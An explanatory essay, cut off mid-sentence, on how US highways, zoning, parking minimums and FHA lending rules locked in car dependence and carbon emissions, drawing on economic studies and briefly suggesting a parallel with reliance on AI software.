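# Car-Dependent Urban Form as Carbon Lock-In, and What It Suggests About Dependence on AI

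## What carbon lock-in and car dependence mean

Carbon lock-in is the inertia of carbon emissions that results when technologies, institutions and everyday behavior reinforce one another. Emissions continue at roughly the same level even after cleaner options appear, because too many other things would have to change at the same time. The car-dependent suburb is a standard example. Its houses are on large lots, some miles from shops, schools and offices in separate zones, and wide roads connect them. This layout leads residents to use oil to travel between home and work.

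In a car-dependent area, a parent might drive a child to school on a weekday morning, drive on to work, drive home, and drive to the supermarket and back in the evening. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025), based on interviews with about 5,000 U.S. residents in 2024, puts the average school-related drive at 7.4 miles, the average commute at 16.0 and the average errand at 7.9. If the parent's five trips match these averages, they add up to about 55 miles and nearly two hours of driving. Most days involve less driving, and the average driver makes 2.44 trips a day, covering 31.1 miles in a total of one hour. Still, each of the parent's five trips is ordinary on its own, and walking to that supermarket at three miles an hour would take more than two and a half hours.

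According to *Summary of Travel Trends* (Bricka, Reuscher and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a federal survey of about 7,500 households, Americans made 92.1 percent of their shopping and errand trips by private vehicle in 2022, 5.1 percent on foot and 1.4 percent by public transit. The high share of car trips could mean that people had no other way to reach the shops, or that they had other ways and disliked them.

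### Three types of lock-in

*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) reviews research on this kind of inertia and sorts it into three types. It treats carbon lock-in as a special case of path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt.

Infrastructural and technological lock-in comes from equipment and structures that cost a lot at the start and last a long time. Power plants run for decades, but street layouts can outlast them by centuries, and some cities still follow patterns that are thousands of years old. In the IPCC's *Urban systems, lock-in, and cascading effects of mitigation strategies*, a diagram that adapts this review, the United Nations climate panel names street layout and the mix of land uses as the features of urban form that matter most. A long life is not the only thing that makes equipment hard to displace, though. Seto and colleagues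 cite an assessment in which a coal plant can run for more than 50 years, yet a carbon tax of up to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide would be enough to bring about its replacement. A gasoline car wears out much sooner, and displacing it would take more than $1,000 per ton. (That estimate dates from the mid-2010s, when electric cars cost far more than they do now.)

Institutional lock-in comes from laws, agencies and ways of making decisions. Seto and colleagues think it differs in kind from technological lock-in because someone usually intends it. People who benefit from a rule write it to last, then use some of the money and influence it brings them to defend it. The outcome may suit them very well even if it is poor for society as a whole.

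Behavioral lock-in is the part that individual habits and shared routines and norms carry.

Seto and colleagues use the car to show how the types of lock-in reinforce one another. Carmakers developed and marketed the automobile and lobbied for highways, which both met and created a demand for individual travel. Suburbs then grew up around driving. Once built, they needed more roads, and their residents had reasons to resist or ignore mass transit. Seto and colleagues also claim that moving out of one type of lock-in hardens the others. This stronger claim is plausible but rests mostly on theory and chosen cases, and they say there is very little evidence on how long different kinds of behavioral lock-in last.

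### Habit and shared practice

Seto and colleagues describe two accounts of behavioral lock-in, which some scholars regard as incompatible.

Psychologists study car dependence in the individual driver. Someone who has just moved to a suburb compares routes, times and costs, and decides to drive. With repetition the comparing stops, and the situation (eight o'clock, coat on, keys by the door) sets off the behavior. People form habits because habits save mental effort, and they form wasteful habits as easily as frugal ones. Drivers with a strong habit look at less information about other ways to travel, and the drive becomes tied to other habits, such as listening to the news. Campaigns that only inform people have had little effect because drivers no longer make the decision that the information is meant to influence. Several habit experiments suggest that a new home or job is a better opportunity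 to change the habit, because it disrupts the cue.

Sociologists start from shared practices, and hold that a routine such as driving to work develops together with roads, technologies, markets and norms. In their view, people mostly take up the practices they find around them. Someone who moves to a suburb learns that the school expects children to arrive by car, that the office is beside a highway exit and that friends meet where there is parking, and may never consciously choose to drive. On this account, cycling to work declined after the 1940s because driving competed with it for investment, road space and time, and offered more comfort.

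The habit and shared-practice accounts predict different outcomes when a person moves to another suburb. If driving is mainly a habit, the move is a good moment to switch to the bus. If it is mainly a shared practice, the person will be driving again within the week, because the new suburb has the same kind of school run and highway exit. Seto and colleagues leave open whether these are two sides of one process or separate processes. Both could easily be at work, since a uniform environment supplies the same cues every day.

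### Car dependence, and what it is not

Car dependence means that people cannot reasonably reach work, shops, schools and services without a car. *Drivers' Perspectives of Car Dependence* (Metz, 2023) traces the concept to a 1995 editorial by Goodwin, who distinguished car-dependent people from car-dependent trips and thought policy would achieve more by targeting the trips. Goodwin also saw dependence as a process in which people who acquire a car come to rely on it more and pay less attention to the alternatives. Later writers added car-dependent places. Metz's definition is broader and also covers people who prefer the car when other modes are available. The narrower definition is more useful for asking what would change behavior, because a new bus line helps people who had no alternative but does little for those who like driving.

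Walk Score, a rating that property listings often display, is a rough measure of a place's car dependence. It gives an address full points for amenities within a five-minute walk and none for those more than thirty minutes away. Addresses that score below 50 are labeled "car-dependent", meaning that most errands require a car. Below 25, almost all errands do. Because the score measures walking, a suburb with a frequent train could get the label even if its residents depend on cars less than the label suggests.

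High car use does not prove that people depend on cars. Metz reports that in 2018 cars carried 32 percent of trips in Copenhagen, where 28 percent went by bicycle, and 35 percent in London, where 36 percent went by public transport. Many of those drivers could presumably have travelled by other means.

Car ownership is different from car dependence. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Vehicles and Travel Demand* (2025), nearly 30 percent of U.S. households with incomes under $25,000 have no vehicle, compared with less than 4 percent of those with incomes above $100,000. Some of the poorer households without a car live in city centers and hardly miss having one. Others live where almost every errand needs a car. They are as dependent on cars as their neighbors who own one, and worse off, because they must pay for rides, ask for them or stay home.

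Preference is the hardest to distinguish from dependence. In a University of Texas at Austin survey of more than 8,000 Americans, reported by the trade news site Smart Cities Dive, 85 percent agreed that owning a car was important to them and 60 percent said they had no reasonable alternative to the way they currently travel. These figures imply that at least 45 percent gave both answers, and that at least 25 percent valued owning a car without reporting that they lacked an alternative. The 60 percent figure relies on respondents' own judgment, however, and if Goodwin is right that drivers stop noticing alternatives, some of them had options they no longer considered.

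Metz thinks that many transport researchers underrate people's preference for cars. People in settled populations travel for about an hour a day on average, so the area they can reach grows roughly with the square of their speed. A driver at 30 kilometers an hour can reach four times the area that a cyclist at 15 can, and 25 times the area that someone on foot can. Metz also cites U.S. evidence that people with access to a car are more likely to get a job, keep it and earn more. But area is only a proxy for the shops and jobs that people want to reach. If a suburb has a quarter as many shops per square kilometer as an older town, its drivers can reach only as many shops as the town's cyclists can. Some of the car's advantage therefore makes up for distances that the car helped to create, and drivers prefer it partly because of where they live.

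Mattioli, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *The political economy of car dependence*, ask how whole societies arrive at this condition. They call a transport system car-dependent when people meet basic needs largely by driving and the lower-carbon ways of meeting those needs have mostly disappeared. They divide such a system into five elements:

- the automotive industry
- the provision of car infrastructure, such as roads and parking
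- land-use patterns that spread cities out
- the provision of public transport, which the system tends to undermine
- cultures of car consumption

Each element supports the other four. For instance, spread-out housing makes good bus service harder to organize, worse service pushes more households to buy cars, and the extra traffic strengthens the case for wider roads. The review puts more weight on organized economic interests than Metz does, and it counts the public's affection for cars as part of the system, whereas Metz treats it as a reason the system is popular. The review uses examples from many countries and periods to show that the links between the elements exist, but it does not measure how strong each link is.

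### Which part of emissions the layout fixes

A simple identity shows where urban form enters the carbon account:

$$E = P \times M \times e \times c$$

Here $E$ is the carbon dioxide that cars in a place emit in a year, $P$ is the number of people, $M$ is the miles driven per person, $e$ is the energy a car uses per mile and $c$ is the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy. Mattioli and colleagues use the standard version in transport research, which multiplies total travel, the share of each mode, energy intensity and fuel carbon intensity, then adds up the modes. Their review covers the two travel terms but not the two technology terms.

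The figures below are round numbers chosen only for illustration. The drop from 8,000 to 6,000 miles is an assumption, not an estimate of what a compact layout achieves.

| Case | People | Miles per person | Energy per mile (megajoules) | CO2 per megajoule (grams) | Total CO2 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting suburb | 10,000 | 8,000 | 5 | 75 | 30,000 |
| Every car uses half the energy | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2.5 | 75 | 15,000 |
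| Compact layout, same cars | 10,000 | 6,000 | 5 | 75 | 22,500 |
| Cars use 20% less energy, driving rises 25% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4 | 75 | 30,000 |

A new vehicle can change $e$, and an electric one changes both $e$ and $c$. Urban form influences $M$ without fully determining it. Residents can combine errands, share rides or work from home, but the layout sets the distance from the house to the supermarket, and a new vehicle doesn't shorten it. The last row of the table shows the pattern that Mattioli and colleagues see in the historical record, where growth in travel has more than cancelled gains in efficiency.

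The terms also change at different speeds. The Federal Highway Administration reports that the average household vehicle is more than ten years old and estimates that a new technology needs at least four to seven years to reach about half of the fleet. If that technology halves energy use, the starting suburb would by then emit about 22,500 tonnes, as much as the compact one with old cars. A street plan takes far longer to replace. Seto and colleagues cite a 2011 calculation that travel on existing roads between existing buildings commits the world to substantial further emissions even if the transport sector decarbonizes ambitiously. The calculation assumes that people keep traveling as much as they do now, by the same modes, so it measures the size of the commitment but not how hard it would be to avoid.

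Carbon lock-in can loosen without any change in car dependence. If $e \times c$ in the identity fell close to zero, the suburb would emit almost no carbon from driving, but its residents would need their cars as much as before.

### Hard to leave, for better or worse

Seto and colleagues call lock-in "normatively neutral". Carbon lock-in is bad because it blocks a change people have good reason to want, but the same mechanism can keep a good arrangement in place. Their example is Germany, where a law that rewarded investment in renewable power created investors and industry associations with a stake in it. Traditional power companies lobbied to overturn the law and failed, which further reassured investors. The idea applies to any arrangement people organize their work and lives around, which could include an office that relies on AI software as well as a suburb that relies on cars.

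Seto and colleagues argue that some patterns are so hard to leave because lock-in has several causes at once, each sufficient on its own, and getting out takes more than getting in did. A modest push early on can decide which pattern takes hold, but later reformers have to change most of the causes together. A good bus to the office, for example, solves the suburban parent's commute but not the school run or the trip to the supermarket. Metz argues that people stay with the car largely because it serves them well. Both explanations can fit the same behavior for decades, but the difference shows when a real alternative appears. People who drove because it suited them will mostly keep driving, while those who had no other way to get around will start to switch.

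## How highways moved homes and jobs outward

A commuter who accepts a thirty-minute drive and averages 20 miles an hour on city streets can live up to 10 miles from work. At 50 miles an hour on a highway, the limit is 25 miles. Reachable area grows with the square of speed, so the land within reach increases just over sixfold, from about 314 square miles to about 1,963. The added land tends to be cheap because it lies more than 10 miles out, where few downtown workers could have lived before.

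Sixfold is an upper limit, because it assumes fast roads in every direction. If one highway runs straight through the center and traffic moves at 20 miles an hour everywhere else, the land within thirty minutes grows by about 70 percent, all of it in two wedges that taper to points 25 miles out on either side. Some suburbs grew in roughly that shape. Interstate 35 opened through Austin, Texas, in the 1950s, and *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (Baum-Snow 2007) shows that nearly all the new housing there between 1950 and 1990 followed the highway north and south.

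The road also increases how much land people want. In the standard economic model of a city, rents fall when more land comes within a given commute, so households take more space. They also spend less on commuting and put part of the savings into a bigger house or lot. Both effects lower the density of the old city, because even the households that stay there take up more room.

Some employers then follow their workers. Others move because they can ship by truck on the highway and no longer need to be near the port or the downtown rail yard. In 1950 half of the 40 million jobs in American metropolitan areas were in central cities, and by 1990 only 27 million of 87 million were.

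Transit loses riders when homes and jobs move outward, because a bus or rail line into downtown fills up when many people live near the line and work near its end. Baum-Snow (2019), in *Urban Transport Expansions and Changes in the Spatial Structure of US Cities*, found that in the 100 largest metropolitan areas the share of commutes that began and ended in a central city fell from 43 percent in 1960 to 16 percent in 2000. Commutes from one suburban address to another, for which a line into downtown is little use, rose from 28 to 43 percent. He did not measure ridership, so the size of the effect on transit is inferred. Transit's finances are consistent with such an effect, though. During the 1970s, according to Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, American transit changed from a private industry funded by fares into a largely public service that needed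 heavy subsidy.

### The 1956 Act

In 1950 the United States had only 341 miles of the limited-access roads (entered and left only at ramps) that would later become interstates. Congress had asked for a plan for a much larger network in 1944, and in 1947 the federal roads commissioner approved one of 37,324 miles. The plan came with almost no money, and the states that built roads anyway mostly borrowed and charged tolls.

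The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 enlarged the interstate system to 41,000 miles and committed the federal government to paying 90 percent of the construction cost. By 1990 the system had 43,420 miles. In the 139 large metropolitan areas that Baum-Snow studied, interstate mileage grew from 161 to 16,716.

The 1944 law called for direct routes between the main cities and industrial centers, and for a network that would serve national defense. It did not mention local travel. But the early design standards specified several routes in each city that met near the business district, with one or more beltways around the city. The 1956 plan also added some roads meant mainly for commuters, and states tended to build their urban sections first. Within about fifteen years, the system had become the main way to drive in and out of the country's cities.

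### Did the highways cause the move?

Between 1950 and 1990, the population of those 139 central cities, within their 1950 boundaries, fell by 17 percent, while the population of their metropolitan areas grew by 72 percent. Many cities annexed land as people spread out (Austin grew from 32 to 218 square miles), so a count that used the changing city limits would have missed much of the movement outward.

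Cities with more highways lost more people, but that alone is weak evidence that highways caused the loss. A state may build highways where it already expects suburbs to grow, or to help a city that is losing people for other reasons.

Baum-Snow avoided this problem by using the 1947 plan. Its routes connected distant places, so the number a metropolitan area got depended on its size and its position between other cities, not on planners' forecasts of suburban growth. He counted "rays", limited-access roads that run from the central business district to the suburbs, so a highway through the city counts as two. He then used only the part of each city's highway building that the plan predicts, a method economists call instrumental variables.

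The method works only if the plan predicts actual construction and is unrelated to other forces pushing people outward. Each planned ray was associated with about half a ray actually built, after adjusting for city size and growth. Three checks support the second condition. Metropolitan areas that grew fast in the 1940s later built more rays, but the plan had not assigned them more. The size of a city's nonwhite population in 1950 did not predict its number of planned rays. Nor does the number of planned rays predict which central cities lost people between 1910 and 1950, before the roads existed, which is a good sign that the plan was not based on expected decline.

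Each ray cut the central city's population by about 9 percent, so one highway through the city, which counts as two rays, cut it by about 18 percent. Roughly half of the effect had appeared by 1970, so the cities were still adjusting long after most of the roads had opened. A simple comparison that doesn't use the 1947 plan gives a smaller figure, about 6 percent per ray. This is odd, because if states had mainly built highways toward booming suburbs, using the plan should have lowered the estimate. Baum-Snow attributes most of the difference to suburban highways that his count leaves out. When he adds them, the two methods give closer estimates, at 4 to 7 percent for each ray of either kind, which he treats as a lower bound.

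He then calculated that without the interstates, the central cities would have grown by 8 percent instead of shrinking by 17. The interstates therefore account for 25 points of the 89-point gap between the cities and their metropolitan areas, and other limited-access roads account for another 3. Together that is a bit under a third of the gap. In the 100 inland areas in his sample, the central cities lost 26 percent, and by the same calculation would still have lost 4 percent without the interstates.

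The estimate per highway is more reliable than this calculation because it compares cities that got more highways with cities that got fewer, and there were many of each. The calculation is about a United States without interstates, which nobody has observed. Some states would presumably have kept building toll roads.

### Living next to a freeway

Easier commuting explains why people would spread out, but it explains less well why so many central cities lost people outright. *Freeway Revolts!* (Brinkman and Lin, 2022) adds a second reason: freeways make the neighborhoods beside them worse places to live. Someone a mile from downtown already has a short trip to work, so a new freeway brings them little benefit, along with noise, pollution and a barrier across the neighborhood. Someone fifteen miles out gets the same noise but also a much faster commute.

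They tested this on neighborhoods in 64 metropolitan areas from 1950 to 2010. Near city centers, neighborhoods next to a freeway declined relative to others at the same distance from downtown. Farther out, the relative decline was smaller, and in some suburbs the neighborhoods next to a freeway gained instead. That pattern is hard to explain if freeways only make commuting easier.

To measure the effect, they built a model of the Chicago area in 2000. In it, a neighborhood beside a freeway is 18 percent less attractive than it would otherwise be, and this penalty almost disappears 2.4 miles away. When they removed the penalty but kept the faster commutes, the city of Chicago's population rose by about 8 percent. They compare this with the 25 points that Baum-Snow attributes to highways and conclude that lower quality of life accounted for about a third of the freeways' effect on central-city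 decline. That share is rough because it compares one city's model with a national estimate.

About half of the harm comes from the freeway acting as a barrier. Using old travel diaries, Brinkman and Lin estimate that trips of up to 3 miles took longer and became less frequent when a new freeway cut across their path. Trips that short are the easiest to make on foot or by bicycle, so a freeway can make a neighborhood more car-dependent even for residents who never use it.

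Residents in the path of urban freeways understood this early, and their protests, the "freeway revolts" of the title, spread to at least 50 cities. Some succeeded. In central neighborhoods, freeways that opened by 1957 closely followed the planned routes, with a correlation of 0.85 between a neighborhood's distance from the nearest completed freeway and its distance from the nearest planned one. By 1993 the correlation had dropped to 0.68. Suburban routes mostly followed the plans.

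### Where the jobs went

Highways moved homes more than they moved jobs. Baum-Snow later used the 1947 plan to study the period from 1960 to 2000 and found that each new ray shifted 14 to 16 percent of a central city's working residents to the suburbs but only 4 to 6 percent of its jobs. Finance, insurance and real estate moved least, probably because those firms gain most from being near one another. An average metropolitan area gained 2.7 rays, which at those rates would have moved 11 to 16 percent of jobs out of the central city. The central-city share of metropolitan jobs fell much more than that, from 61 percent to 34 percent, so most of the decline needs another explanation.

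Cheaper freight may also help explain why homes and jobs moved outward. Velásquez (2024), in *Highways, Commuting and Trade*, points out that highways lowered the cost of shipping goods between cities as well as the cost of commuting. A Baltimore firm can sell in New York even though hardly anyone commutes there, so a suburban site on Interstate 95 toward New York gained more from the new road than one on Interstate 70 toward Pittsburgh, a smaller market. Across U.S. counties, a one-standard-deviation improvement in access to markets raised population and employment by about 10 percent over 40 years, compared with about 1 percent for the same improvement in access to jobs by commuting.

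In simulations, Velásquez finds that highways account for 15 percent of suburban growth and 33 percent of the decline of urban cores since 1960. Cheaper commuting alone explains most of the suburban effect, but in that simulation the suburbs draw their people from rural areas. The cores shrink only when shipping also gets cheaper. This result depends on the model, especially its assumption that places become more attractive as they gain people, which Velásquez estimates stops applying above about 200,000 residents.

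Three studies have now arrived at about a third, and they do not mean the same thing.

| Study | A third of what | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Baum-Snow (2007) | The gap between central-city and metropolitan growth, due to highways | 139 metropolitan areas, 1950–1990 |
| Brinkman and Lin | The highways' effect on central cities, due to worse living conditions nearby | A model of Chicago in 2000 and the national estimate |
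| Velásquez | The decline of urban-core counties, due to highways | A simulation of U.S. counties, 1960–2020 |

The estimates in the first and last rows differ more than they seem to. Baum-Snow's figures imply that central cities as a group would not have declined without the interstates, while Velásquez's imply that two thirds of the decline would have happened anyway. Geography explains part of the difference. A county is often larger than a 1950 city, so in county data a family that moves from downtown to the edge of the same county does not count as leaving. Method explains another part, and there is no good way yet to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

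In London, by contrast, commuter railways spread homes outward but drew jobs into the center between 1850 and 1920, according to work cited by Baum-Snow. Both railways and highways let people live farther out by making travel faster. But rail commuters still traveled to one central area that trains could serve, while jobs as well as homes spread out as American highways were built.

### More road, more driving

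New roads also add traffic, even if nobody moves house. A wider highway makes driving faster, so people take trips they would have skipped or drive to farther shops, until the road fills up and most of the time saving is gone. Transport researchers call this induced travel.

Duranton and Turner estimated how much driving increases when cities add highway lanes, using data from 228 U.S. metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Because governments may build more roads where they expect more traffic, Duranton and Turner used the 1947 interstate plan, railroad routes from 1898 and the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850 to isolate the effect of roads on driving. Many modern highways follow the old railroad and expedition routes, which are unlikely to have been chosen with late twentieth-century traffic in mind. The study's preferred estimate of the elasticity of vehicle miles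 traveled with respect to lane miles is 1.03. This means that 10 percent more interstate lane miles leads to about 10.3 percent more driving on interstates, which leaves each lane about as busy as before.

They also tried to trace where the extra traffic comes from.

| Source | Share of the extra interstate traffic |
|---|---|
| Trucks and other commercial driving | 19 to 29 percent |
| More driving by existing residents | 9 to 39 percent |
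| People moving into the area | 5 to 21 percent |
| Traffic diverted from other roads | 0 to 10 percent |

The high ends of the ranges add up to 99 percent and the low ends to 33, so either the true shares are near the top of their ranges or something is missing from the list. The effect on an individual household is much smaller than an elasticity of one might suggest. Interstates carry only about a quarter of the traffic in urban areas, and Duranton and Turner estimate that 10 percent more interstate raises a person's driving on all roads by about 1 percent. This small increase in the miles-per-person term of the emissions identity is in addition to any driving the road adds by moving homes outward.

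Similarly, if a bus takes a driver off a crowded highway, another driver fills the space. Duranton and Turner found no sign that cities with more buses had less interstate traffic. The buses may still have been useful to their riders, but neither wider roads nor more buses can be expected to cure congestion. Duranton and Turner suggest charging for driving at busy times.

Researchers disagree about how far the figure of 1.03 applies to a given road. Most earlier studies covered smaller areas and found elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Duranton and Turner's estimates range from about 0.6 to 0.75 when they use only the exploration routes and allow for population, and from 1.0 to 1.1 when they use only the 1947 plan. Their estimate also falls from 1.18 in 1983 to 0.93 in 2003, though the drop is too small to rule out chance. One explanation they offer is that the most useful stretches of highway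 were built first.

The argument matters in California because state law requires environmental reviews of highway expansions to estimate the extra driving. Reviewers use a calculator with an elasticity of 1.0 for interstates and 0.75 for other major highways, according to Caltrans, the state's transportation department. *Induced Travel Estimation Revisited* (Manville, 2024) reexamines this method. A recorded edition from UCLA ITS, the transportation institute that published the report, describes an elasticity of one as the consensus finding. It gives an example in which 20 new lane miles in the Riverside and San Bernardino area produce 100.9 million extra vehicle miles a year, or about 13,800 vehicles per lane per day. Using an elasticity of one means assuming that a new lane will carry as much traffic as the region's average lane already does.

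An average like that can be wrong for a particular project even if it is right for the region. A new lane on a road that already flows freely saves nobody any time, so it should induce little driving, while a second bridge at a bottleneck might induce a lot. Caltrans acknowledges that results will vary from the average and is funding research on bottlenecks and on elasticities that leave out trucks. By Duranton and Turner's accounting, leaving out trucks would reduce the increase in driving from 10 percent more interstate from about 10 percent to 7 or 8 percent.

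### Other reasons people left

In a 2006 Brown University announcement, Baum-Snow said cities would probably have spread out even without the interstates, though "the population shift would not have been nearly as sizable."

Some of the shift followed almost automatically from population growth. A city already built up in 1950 could not take in its share of a metropolitan area that grew by 72 percent. In the 2007 estimates, 10 percent growth in a metropolitan area was associated with only about 4 percent growth in its central city, so most of the newcomers would have settled outside the old city boundaries under almost any road policy.

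Rising incomes may also have moved people outward, since richer households buy more space and space is cheaper farther out, but the evidence is mixed. Baum-Snow followed the same cities from decade to decade. In one version of the analysis, a 10 percent rise in income was associated with a fall of about 3 percent in central-city population. In another, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

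Baum-Snow doubts that race, the explanation most Americans would name first, can fully account for the move outward. He accepts the evidence that white households left central cities as Black residents arrived (white flight), and that people also left in response to school desegregation and crime. But a family that leaves because of a city's schools has to cross the city line, and many people moved outward while staying in the same city. The population inside the 1950 boundaries fell by 17 percent, while the population inside the cities' actual, expanding limits rose by 14 percent.

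Race also affected where the roads went. Brinkman and Lin found that later freeways increasingly ran through neighborhoods that were less dense, more Black and less educated in 1950. Land there may have been cheaper, and the residents may have been less able to use the public hearings and reviews that came out of the freeway revolts.

These causes overlap, so their shares should not be expected to add up to 100 percent. A white family in the 1960s that wanted to leave a desegregating school district still needed a house within reach of work, and a new highway could make one reachable. That move counts toward both the highway's 18 percent and white flight. The family also needed a mortgage and a suburb that allowed the kind of house it wanted, which depended on lending and zoning rules.

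## How zoning, parking and lending rules fixed low density

Highways put cheap land within reach of commuters, but rules limited what builders could do with it. Zoning kept shops and apartments away from houses, lot-size rules spread houses out, and parking rules spread shops out. Federal mortgage standards favored developers who built uniform tracts. Each rule has a plausible purpose, such as quiet streets or enough parking, but adds distance between a house and the things its residents need.

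These rules have the most effect when they come before the buildings. *What if you build it and they don't come?* (Brooks and Denoeux, 2021) points out that zoning an existing neighborhood mostly ratifies what is there, since few voters would back a law that made owners tear down their buildings. On empty land, every builder has to follow the zoning map. New York City passed the first comprehensive American zoning law in 1916, and more than 700 other cities followed within twenty years (Shertzer, Twinam and Walsh, 2018, *Zoning and the economic geography of cities*). Zoning therefore came after the streetcar neighborhoods and before most of the car suburbs.

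### Shops away from houses

The legal basis for American zoning comes from a dispute over 68 vacant acres in Euclid, Ohio, a village outside Cleveland. Ambler Realty owned the land and hoped to develop it for industry. In November 1922 the village adopted an ordinance that divided all its land into six classes of use and regulated building heights and lot areas, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. The ordinance barred factories from much of Ambler's land but allowed houses there. Ambler sued, and a federal judge ruled for the company.

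In 1926 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three, holding that a ban on shops in residential districts, or on apartment houses among detached houses, was not "clearly arbitrary and unreasonable". Justice George Sutherland, usually a conservative on property rights, wrote that the apartment house is very often "a mere parasite" on the open space around it. According to a history from Case Western Reserve University, Ambler might have won if Alfred Bettman, a Cincinnati lawyer, had not sought a rehearing and filed a persuasive brief supporting the village.

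After *Euclid*, a city could safely ban groceries from streets of houses. Chicago shows what such rules changed, because its planners surveyed the whole city in 1922, just before its first zoning law. Shertzer and colleagues digitized the survey and found that 82 percent of blocks in the built-up part of the city had some commercial activity. Almost every place in the city was within a tenth of a mile of a shop or other business, about two minutes on foot. The 1923 ordinance confined commerce to main streets and some large tracts, and by 2005 the actual pattern of land use was much closer to the ordinance than to the 1922 survey.

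Shops might have left the side streets even without zoning, as stores grew larger and customers bought cars. To test this, Shertzer and colleagues compared blocks within 500 feet of a boundary between a residential zone and a zone that allowed commerce. Blocks on the two sides had similar neighbors and the same access to transport, but those on the commercial side were about 20 percentage points more likely to have commercial activity in 2005. There was no such difference at boundaries where both sides allowed shops. This is good evidence that zoning affected where shops located, even in a city with a reputation for bending its rules.

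Chicago's version did not force anyone to drive. If commercial streets are half a mile apart, no house between them is more than a quarter mile from one, or about five minutes on foot. The distances grow when a suburb applies the same principle to larger areas. If all the shops are along a highway on one side of a residential district two miles deep, a household on the far side has a forty-minute walk each way.

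### One house per lot

The economist William Fischel argues that motor vehicles helped create the demand for zoning. *Vestiges of Transit* (Brooks and Lutz, 2011), a preliminary draft of a study of Los Angeles, summarizes his argument. In streetcar suburbs, apartments stood close to the line and single-family houses a few blocks back, while heavy industry stayed near railroads and docks because it could not move freight cheaply elsewhere. Trucks let factories move to cheap land in residential areas, and buses, which could run down any street, made it easier for poorer households to live near richer ones. Homeowners who had relied on the rails to keep factories and poorer households at a distance now wanted zoning laws to do so.

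A single-family district allows one household per lot and bans duplexes, townhouses and small apartment buildings. At first these districts covered little land in some cities. In Chicago in 1923, only 3 percent of the census districts that Shertzer and colleagues studied had any single-family zoning, and limits elsewhere in the city were loose. The economist Homer Hoyt joked that Chicago's zoning allowed enough building to house the whole population of the United States. Los Angeles was the first city to protect single-family homes specifically, but its early code did not limit density outside single-family districts. Detailed limits on the size and bulk of buildings became widespread only in the 1950s and 1960s, when the interstates were also being built.

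Early single-family zoning lowered density where it applied. In Chicago, one standard deviation more of both single-family zoning and the lowest height category was associated with about 7 fewer people per acre in 2000, in a city that averaged 28.

A minimum lot size works more directly, because it limits how many houses fit within walking distance of any given place. The Los Angeles draft gives average minimums of about 6,200 square feet for properties within a kilometer of an old streetcar line and about 14,800 for those more than three kilometers away. If streets, schools and parks take up a quarter of the land and builders use the smallest lots allowed, a circle with a half-mile radius holds about 2,650 houses under the first minimum and about 1,100 under the second.

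With the smaller lots, the 2,000 households a grocer needs to stay in business all live within 0.43 miles of the store, and most could walk. With the larger lots, they are spread over a radius of 0.67 miles. Distances generally grow with the square root of lot size, so doubling the minimum lot size makes every such trip about 40 percent longer. Larger lots also leave fewer people living close enough to a bus stop to use it.

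### Four parking spaces per thousand square feet

A parking minimum sets the number of off-street spaces that an owner must provide before opening a building. A stall, with its share of the driving aisles, takes about 325 square feet, so a rule of four stalls per 1,000 square feet of shop floor requires about 1,300 square feet of parking, more than the shop floor itself.

If $n$ is the number of stories and $S$ the area of the site, and all the parking is at ground level, the building's footprint $F$ has to satisfy

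$$F + 1.3\,nF = S$$

For a site of 10,000 square feet this gives:

| Stories | Footprint (sq ft) | Parking (sq ft) | Total floor space (sq ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,348 | 5,652 | 4,348 |
| 2 | 2,778 | 7,222 | 5,556 |
| 3 | 2,041 | 7,959 | 6,122 |
| 4 | 1,613 | 8,387 | 6,452 |

If the required parking is at ground level, a one-story shop can cover about 43 percent of its site, before any allowance for landscaping or setbacks from the street. Building higher helps little because each new floor needs a parking area larger than the floor itself, so total floor space can never exceed 77 percent of the site. A parking garage would avoid this limit, but its cost is justified only where land is expensive. An old main-street building that fills its lot has no room for the required parking, so unless the city exempts it, a new owner may have to leave it as it is or tear it down.

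The parking rule also lengthens the street. Twenty shops, each 20 feet wide and 100 feet deep, make a row 400 feet long, which takes a minute and a half to walk. If each shop must provide 1,300 square feet of parking per 1,000 square feet of floor, on sites of the same depth, the row becomes 920 feet long. A customer with three errands is then more likely to drive between them, and needs a parking space each time. Customers who walk don't use the parking but help pay for it through the price of the goods.

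Parking minimums make the most difference where land is expensive or many customers arrive on foot, which means in the older neighborhoods that were least dependent on cars. In a suburb where everyone drives, developers would build plenty of parking without a law. According to a 2019 report from the UCLA Lewis Center, a policy institute, parking minimums, low density limits and bans on apartments all hold back new housing near transit in Los Angeles, and much of the dense housing from the streetcar era would be illegal to build today. Brooks and Lutz found in a 2011 draft that codes in Los Angeles County in the late 1990s required an average of about two covered parking spaces per property, both close to the old streetcar lines and far from them.

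### What mortgage underwriters rewarded

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which Congress created in 1934, insured lenders against losses on home loans. Its staff rated each property and neighborhood before agreeing to insure a mortgage. A poor rating could leave buyers without an insured loan, so builders had good reason to build houses that would rate well.

The agency's *Underwriting Manual* (1936) gave good marks where the same deed restrictions, or covenants (conditions on land that bind its later owners), covered a broad area and governed the type of structure, its use and "racial occupancy". If adjacent blocks had different restrictions, the manual treated the protection as inadequate. It also warned against places in the path of business expansion. The 1938 edition, excerpted in Who Built America?'s *A Government Guide to Redlining*, told staff that undeveloped areas needed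 the most protection and should generally get a high rating only where the city enforced adequate zoning or where covenants covered "the entire tract".

A developer with a few hundred acres of farmland could therefore either mix some shops and apartments among the houses and risk a lower rating, or write one set of covenants for the whole tract and make the houses easier to sell. The second plan left the nearest shop outside the tract, so people in larger tracts had to travel farther to reach it. The same covenants kept out Black families, and the manual's standard called for both uniform buildings and residents of a single race.

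The manuals show what the agency wanted, but not how many developers changed their plans in response. Many would have built only houses anyway, because houses sold. The federal standard's main effect was probably to make private covenants and local zoning routine, so that even a town with little interest in planning had a financial reason to adopt them.

### The streetcar map of Los Angeles

Around 1900, Los Angeles County was building one of the largest streetcar networks in the world. Its biggest investor, Henry Huntington, made most of his fortune by selling land next to the tracks, so he built lines into areas where few people lived yet. Ridership per person peaked around 1920. Riders then switched to cars, operators replaced streetcars with buses, and the last line closed in 1963. If cities adjusted quickly to new ways of traveling, the old routes should by now have little to do with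 where people live.

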